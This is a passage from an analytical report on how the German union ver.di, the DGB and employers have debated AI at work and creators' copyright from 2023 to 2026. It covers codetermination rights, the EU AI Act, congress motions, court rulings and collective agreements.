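The journalism paper went furthest on codetermination. The section accused some employers of introducing AI almost by blackmail, playing the technology off against existing jobs. It argued that employees should have a say over AI systems that could replace jobs, monitor performance or increase the workload. It described the necessary change to the Works Constitution Act as a clarification, but a real say over software that replaces jobs would be a new right, because section 87 of the act covers monitoring but not job losses.

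Even the existing rights were hard to use in practice. A works council member told the summer academy that her publishing house had introduced an AI program without fully knowing how it worked or what it would lead to. She felt the matter was slipping away from the council. Freitag added that many works councils had not yet taken up AI, and saw a massive need for training.

### The creators' letter on the EU AI Act

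Creators had made similar demands to the EU before either section published its paper. On 19 April 2023, 43 associations and unions addressed an open letter to the European Parliament, Commission and Council, which were working on the AI Act, the EU's planned law on artificial intelligence. The letter, *Urheber:innen und Künstler:innen fordern Maßnahmen zum Schutz vor generativer KI* (2023), came from Initiative Urheberrecht, an alliance of authors' and performers' organizations. It is unconfirmed whether ver.di signed it, but the union and the dju did sign the alliance's later appeal to the German government, *AI Act* (2024).

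The signatories wanted companies to be allowed to offer large AI models on the European market only if they disclosed their training material, proved that they had a legal basis for using it, and accepted liability for what the models produced. They also wanted to bar providers of such models from running search engines or social media, where they could favour their own generated content over human work.

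| Subject | AI paper, 2018–2019 | Arts leaflet, September 2023 | Journalism paper, September 2023 | Creators' letter, April 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works used to train models | Not covered | Prior consent, payment, disclosure | Payment | Disclosure, proof of a legal basis, compensation |
| Labels | Chatbots and artificial voices | AI products in general | Media content, with the degree of AI use | Not a main demand |
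| Checks on systems | Testing and impact assessment | Certification involving creators | Certified tools only | Minimum requirements for market access |
| Codetermination | Early participation, stronger say on personality rights | Agreements on AI, disclosure by employers | A say over job losses, monitoring and workload | Not a main demand |
| Liability | Product liability | None | None reported | Liability for all generated content |

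The clearest addition to ver.di's programme since 2019 is the claim on works used to train models. The union had already demanded labels and codetermination, and the sections widened those demands. Free choice of tools also has a precedent in ver.di's ethical guidelines on AI, which Julia Meisner of the German Informatics Society dated to early 2020. She praised them for calling so early for AI to give employees more room to act and decide.

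The arts section wanted to reverse the rule that creators have to object to the use of their works. The letter's signatories attacked the text-and-data-mining exception but accepted that rule in their proposals for the AI Act. Under those proposals, a company would have to show that it had looked for objections, respected them, and compensated everyone whose works it had used without consent. If the freelance author did nothing, the company could copy her stories but would have to pay her.

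The signatories had practical reasons to oppose the exception. The German government had said in January 2023 that it would leave the technical form of an objection to be settled in practice, so creators could not be sure how to word a valid one. Initiative Urheberrecht also warned that companies could get round objections by obtaining data from research institutions, because creators cannot forbid text and data mining by those institutions. The risk is real, but the directive permits the institutions to copy works for scientific research, which does not necessarily allow a company to use the copies for a commercial product.

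Their historical argument is weaker in that it relies on a passage in the 2019 directive about copying by research organizations, while companies fall under a separate exception. The passage describes any harm to rights holders as minimal, and they concluded that lawmakers cannot have had today's mass copying in mind. The passage does not prove this, though it is still plausible because lawmakers in 2019 had not seen ChatGPT.

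None of the letter's main demands concerns works councils. The signatories issued their warning together with publishers, broadcasters, and film and music companies. Creators and these companies share an interest in being paid by AI firms, but ver.di's sections also had to deal with the companies as employers and clients.

When Nadine Müller spoke in November 2023, the Parliament, Council and Commission had not yet agreed on a final text of the EU's AI Act. She noted that the Parliament wanted to require consultation before employers introduce AI, and to ban systems that recognize emotions. In 2018, Mühlberg had wanted to keep such systems out of call centres. Müller also warned that technical standards would fill in much of the detail, and that unions had hardly any influence on those standards.

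## Campaigns on codetermination and copyright since 2023

In June 2026, almost three years after the Berlin congress, Nadine Müller again explained ver.di's policy on AI, to a conference of the main staff council of Berlin's state administration. Her slides started from the position paper of 2018 and 2019 and the ethical guidelines, which she now dated to 2020. She still listed the September 2023 papers of the two creative sections as "work in progress" and did not mention any congress resolution.

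Several of ver.di's codetermination demands since 2023 have precedents in congress resolutions from 2015 and 2019, though the details come from other sources. No such precedents are on record for its campaigns on copyright and European AI.

### AI in public offices

The organizers of the Berlin conference had Müller speak against AI and Ralph Naumann, a consultant, speak for it. Naumann argued that the administration is losing experienced staff while its tasks remain and citizens expect more. He said AI could check whether an application is complete, pass it to the right office and draft the decision, and an official would stay responsible for the result. He acknowledged that AI makes mistakes.

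Müller discussed jobs, citing a broadcaster's report that Lufthansa planned to cut 4,000 posts by 2030 and expected AI to streamline the organization. The same report mentioned an ifo survey in which 27 percent of companies said they wanted to use AI to cut jobs, by about eight percent on average. The companies may not carry out these intentions. Müller also noted that the health insurer AOK Nordost switched off an AI-based virtual care adviser because hardly anyone used it.

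The conference also discussed a framework agreement on AI between administration and staff representatives. Under the agreement, staff representatives take part early. The two sides treat new systems differently from upgrades, updates and patches, and they review systems that continue to learn. A human makes the final decision. Staff representatives have access to a central register of all AI systems.

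If a housing benefit office bought a program that sorts applications, the staff council would be involved before the program starts, and probably again if an upgrade let the program draft refusals. A security patch would presumably not reopen the talks. This arrangement comes close to the "procedural" codetermination that Müller had found lacking in the Works Council Modernization Act. It also fits the Leipzig congress's call for wider codetermination when employers introduce technology, although the outline of the agreement does not mention that vote.

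ver.di had already issued a statement on AI in public administration in January 2024. Its text remains untraced, so it is no evidence for or against the influence of the congress.

### Impact assessments under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets stricter rules for systems it classes as high-risk. These include many systems that select applicants, assign tasks based on a person's behaviour or evaluate performance. If an insurer used a claims program that rates its clerks, it would have to inform them and their works council beforehand and have competent people supervise the program.

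From the unions' point of view, the act has two gaps. A supplier whose product does not profile people can argue that it only does narrow preparatory work, such as sorting files, and so falls outside the high-risk class. Private employers that use AI to manage staff also generally do not have to assess its effects on fundamental rights, because the act requires this assessment mainly from public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for certain credit and insurance decisions about customers.

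In March 2026 the DGB (2026) responded to the European Commission's "digital omnibus", a package of changes to EU digital law, by demanding that impact assessments be the rule for AI in employment. It also opposed special rules for using personal data to train AI models and an unlimited delay of the duties for high-risk AI.

An employer would then have to examine a system's consequences even if the supplier considered it harmless. In its paper of 2018 and 2019, ver.di had asked for a similar impact assessment in line with data protection law. The closest reported decision from the 2019 congress is the general demand for regulated use of technology. The DGB's proposal goes further than both because it would cover employment as a whole.

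### The DGB congress of May 2026

The DGB held its congress in Berlin from 10 to 13 May 2026. The delegates adopted two motions (*Anträge*) that deal with AI at work in some detail: B03 on codetermination and B06 on employees' rights. AI also appears in motions B09 on the labour market and D08 on large technology companies.

| Motion | What the DGB resolved on AI | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| B03 | An enforceable right to agreements on the process of introducing AI | Adopted with changes |
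| B06 | Codetermination on risk classes, impact assessments and evaluation; a law on employee data | Adopted with changes |
| B09 | AI as a cause of partly disruptive change in the labour market | Adopted with changes |
| D08 | Less dependence on large technology companies, limits on their use of European data to train AI | Adopted |

These are resolutions of the DGB, not of a ver.di congress. ver.di was still involved in them, because the DGB's federal executive, which includes the chairs of the member unions, moved all four. B06 commits "the DGB and its member unions", including ver.di, to campaign for the resolution's demands.

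B03 would change the most for works councils. The DGB wants councils to be able to enforce a process agreement, which sets out how an employer plans, introduces and later changes a system. At the insurer, such an agreement might require a trial in one department, a joint review of the figures after six months, and new talks if the supplier adds functions. Under section 87, the council can already negotiate over monitoring, but it has no general right to such a procedure.

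The DGB gave even higher priority to more binding rights on staff planning, staffing levels and job security. Those rights would address the works council's lack of a veto over job losses. B03 also calls for easier access to experts, a general right for works councils to take the initiative wherever they have codetermination, and an hour a week for employees to take part in changes at work. The DGB referred to its 2022 draft of a new Works Constitution Act for the legal details.

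In B06 the DGB added a traffic-light system for AI applications, protection against discrimination by algorithms, and health risk assessments adapted to AI. An amendment, B06-Ä02, widened this part, and the motions committee recommended it in reworded form after consulting its proposer. The DGB's papers do not name the proposer. The final text and ver.di's ethical guidelines both cover usefulness, room to act and decide, training, job security and the protection of personal data. This overlap may reflect ver.di's influence, but such ideas were by then widely shared among the unions.

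ver.di's 2015 congress had already called for a separate employee data law, according to Balke-Esposito's summary. In 2026 the DGB reaffirmed its own demand for such a law and wanted courts to disregard findings that employers had obtained by breaking data protection rules. It did not mention ver.di's vote.

The DGB also acknowledged that its strategy of strengthening rights does not help employees without a works council, and Germany has fewer and fewer works councils. It proposed regional networks of employees from small companies, with AI as one possible subject, and a requirement that employers hold yearly information meetings on founding works councils.

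Little of this had become law by May 2026, when the DGB was still waiting for the federal government to carry out the codetermination reform announced in the coalition agreement. Existing rights still matter to employers. The law firm Covington's guide *German co-determination framework for employers (As of July 2026)* (2026) advises companies to assess early whether they need to involve the works council. Its examples of AI use range from drafting documents to personnel decisions.

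### The employers' case

The employers' confederation BDA argued against new EU rules on AI and "algorithmic management" in *KI am Arbeitsplatz*, a position paper from February 2026. The paper is only an indirect answer to the DGB's demands about German works councils, but its reasoning applies to much of what the unions want.

The BDA argued that several laws already cover the subject. Data protection law restricts what employers may do with personal data. The AI Act requires human supervision and information for employees. EU health and safety rules oblige employers to consult employees when they plan new technology, and another directive provides for information and consultation on major changes in how work is organized. The BDA wanted cross-references between these laws so that a company would have to meet each requirement only once.

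It also objected that the term algorithmic management is too broad, because it covers any software that automates part of a manager's job, with or without AI. Companies have used such programs for decades to plan shifts, assign tasks and check quality, and new duties would disrupt these established practices as well as new ones. It opposed adding national requirements to EU law, since differing rules raise costs for companies that operate across borders.

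The BDA argued that all this hurts the economy. It cited a study in which only 37 percent of companies in Germany used AI and a 2023 survey by the industry association Bitkom in which 85 percent of companies called data protection the greatest obstacle. Another 2023 study estimated that generative AI could add up to 330 billion euros to Germany's economic output. Where AI at work needs rules, the BDA preferred collective agreements, which unions and employers can adapt to their industry.

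The point about duplication is serious, because data protection law often requires an impact assessment before an employer monitors staff systematically, and a second one under the AI Act would partly repeat it. But the data protection assessment deals with risks from processing data and need not include, for example, whether clerks will have to work faster. A single assessment covering both would give the BDA the simplicity it wants and achieve most of the DGB's purpose.

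The figures are weaker support. The Bitkom survey measured what companies feared before the AI Act was in force, Google commissioned the study that produced the 330 billion euro figure, and none of the numbers concerns codetermination. The BDA also reported that 62.1 percent of employees already use AI. This does not contradict the 37 percent, which counts companies, but it makes it harder to argue that the law keeps AI out of workplaces. The unions have no strong data to counter these figures. The DGB itself wrote in *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2026), a special issue of its newsletter, that reliable studies of AI's effects on employees are rare.

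The BDA and the DGB disagree mainly over who has the power to decide. Most of the rights on the BDA's list let employees be informed or consulted before the employer decides, while the DGB wants rights that oblige an employer to reach agreement. The DGB regards the AI Act's opening clause, which lets member states adopt rules more favourable to employees, as an achievement of the European unions and a reason for a German law. The BDA would see such a law as one more additional rule to prevent.

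Bitkom's preference for collective agreements is closer to ver.di's practice, as the arrangements at Ergo and Telekom show. Bitkom also published a guide to the main points of a works agreement on AI, *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung* (2026). But such agreements protect only employees whose employer signs one, and the DGB noted in B03 that collective agreement coverage was still falling.

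In September 2026 the dispute extended to works councils' existing rights. The metalworkers' union IG Metall rejected employers' proposals to restrict them, according to a report by the news agency dpa-AFX (*IG Metall*, 2026).

### Two joint papers

On 10 November 2026 the research institute Fraunhofer IAO presented *Gute Arbeit mit KI* (2026), a position paper it had written with ver.di. The paper sets out ten theses on designing work so that technical possibilities and innovation go together with employees' interests. According to its subtitle, it aims to involve employees and strengthen innovation.

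The wording of the ten theses has not been found, so it is unclear what they mean by "involving" employees. The term can mean asking clerks in a workshop what they think of a new program, which falls well short of codetermination. ver.di has long wanted both this kind of consultation and codetermination. The theses are a joint paper with a research institute, so their standing differs from that of a resolution.

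In December the DGB and the BDA agreed on a common position on the opportunities AI offers the economy but not on the role of codetermination, according to *DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung* (2026), a report on the website FinanzNachrichten. This was hardly surprising after B03 and the BDA's February paper. The DGB could not easily sign a text without stronger rights seven months after its delegates had voted for them, and the BDA had spent the past year opposing additional rules.

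### Payment and consent for creators

ver.di took its case for creators to the Bundestag's culture committee in March 2024. Lisa Mangold argued there that a cultural policy separate from social policy leads artists to exploit themselves. She asked for transparent base fees, rising over time, as a condition of public funding, and for stronger rights for authors. A base fee would help a translator on a subsidized project if machine drafts push down her rates. It would do nothing for her work for private clients, and it has no counterpart in the reported congress decisions of 2015 and 2019.

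The arts section's demand of September 2023 that companies ask first is still the plainest statement from within ver.di on the text-and-data-mining exception. In June 2026 Müller summarized the section's aim as stronger copyright, again without a congress vote to support it. Initiative Urheberrecht, the authors' alliance behind the open letter of April 2023, has since moved from a right to object towards the section's position. *Leitplanken für generative KI* (2026), its February 2026 statement to the same Bundestag committee, calls for prior consent, payment and effective enforcement. The alliance speaks for more than 40 organizations, so the change cannot be attributed to ver.di alone.

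The legal scholar Katharina de la Durantaye instead proposed a levy that would return part of the profits from generative AI to artists. Nobody would have to prove that a particular story had gone into a particular model. But a levy alone would not give authors the right to refuse, which the arts section wanted.

Section 44b has not changed in the way the creators want, but the courts have partly defined its scope. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, the music collecting society, against OpenAI. The company's models had memorized song lyrics and could reproduce them, and the court held that the exception did not cover this. A month later the Hamburg Higher Regional Court rejected a photographer's claim against LAION, an association that had copied his picture while building an AI training dataset.

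Under the rulings, the freelance author with stories on her website still has to object if she does not want companies to copy them. She can invoke the Munich judgment if a company's model can reproduce one of her stories almost word for word, but she has no claim if the model only produces competent stories of the same kind and she loses clients to it. Since August 2025 the AI Act has also required providers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training material, but the summary need not name her website.

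Politicians had still not settled the question of payment by the summer of 2026. In *Den Einsatz von künstlicher Intelligenz im Journalismus transparent gestalten* (2026), the parliament of Lower Saxony asked the state government to push at federal and EU level for fair pay when companies use copyrighted works to train AI. It referred to section 32 of the Copyright Act, which does little for creators who have not granted AI companies a licence.

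Actors have made more progress through bargaining. In February 2025 ver.di and the actors' union BFFS announced an agreement on generative AI with the Produktionsallianz, the association of film and television producers. It sets rules on consent and pay for digital replicas of actors and includes transparency requirements. ver.di called it probably the first German collective agreement on AI, and admitted that it did not solve every problem. The agreement gives actors much of what the arts section had demanded for creators in general. It works because producers and actors already deal with each other, whereas an illustrator has no such relationship with a company that collects her pictures from the web.

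### The dju and the newsrooms

In August 2026 the publisher DuMont announced that it would close the Rheinische Redaktionsgemeinschaft, a company that supplied regional pages and local sport to the *Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger* and other titles. The closure would eliminate more than 50 jobs, and according to media reports AI played a part in the decision.

In *Grenzen der KI im Journalismus* (2026), published by Menschen Machen Medien, the dju's federal managing director, Danica Bensmail, responded to the spread of AI without rules. She said that publishers may use AI only to the extent that they have made a binding agreement with their newsrooms, and that managers who ignore such agreements or have none devalue journalistic work. The article also pointed readers to the dju's five points on AI but did not mention any congress resolution.

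Her demand resembles the one in the journalism paper of September 2023 but is stricter in one respect. The paper called for a say over certain AI systems, whereas Bensmail's rule would bar publishers without an agreement from using AI at all. She described the newsroom as the publisher's partner, but a newsroom itself has no legal power to make an employer sign, so the works council or the union would have to negotiate for it.

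Works councils also have fewer rights at publishers, because German law limits codetermination in media companies to protect the freedom of the press. When such a company closes a department, the council can essentially negotiate only over compensation. In B03 the DGB repeated its demand to narrow these special rules. Unless they are narrowed, a right to process agreements might help journalists less than insurance clerks.

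### Werneke's call for European AI

In November 2026 Frank Werneke, ver.di's chair since 2019, called for Europe to develop its own AI. According to *Verdi-Chef will eigene europäische KI-Entwicklung* (2026), the union wants more independence from US and Chinese manufacturers.

None of ver.di's known congress decisions contains this demand. The 2019 resolution E 135 deals with AI for autonomous weapons and leaves open who should build AI for civilian use. The 2008 Berlin Manifesto, which calls for open standards, is closer to the demand, but it is not a congress decision.

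The closest resolution is the DGB's D08, from six months earlier. The DGB called on the state to give massive support to a European digital ecosystem and to make Germany and the EU less dependent on foreign operating systems, cloud services and software. It also called for powers to require non-EU cloud providers to store data in Europe and to forbid them to train AI models on it. Werneke went further than the motion, which concentrates on American companies and contains no demand for a European AI model as such, on both points.

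Like the unions, the employers' association BDA wants technological sovereignty for the EU. It expects to achieve this through simpler rules, while the DGB relies on public money and stricter competition law. The goal is partly awkward for ver.di because it affects the union's own members. European developers, like American ones, would need texts and pictures for training, and the arts section's demand for consent and payment would apply to them too.
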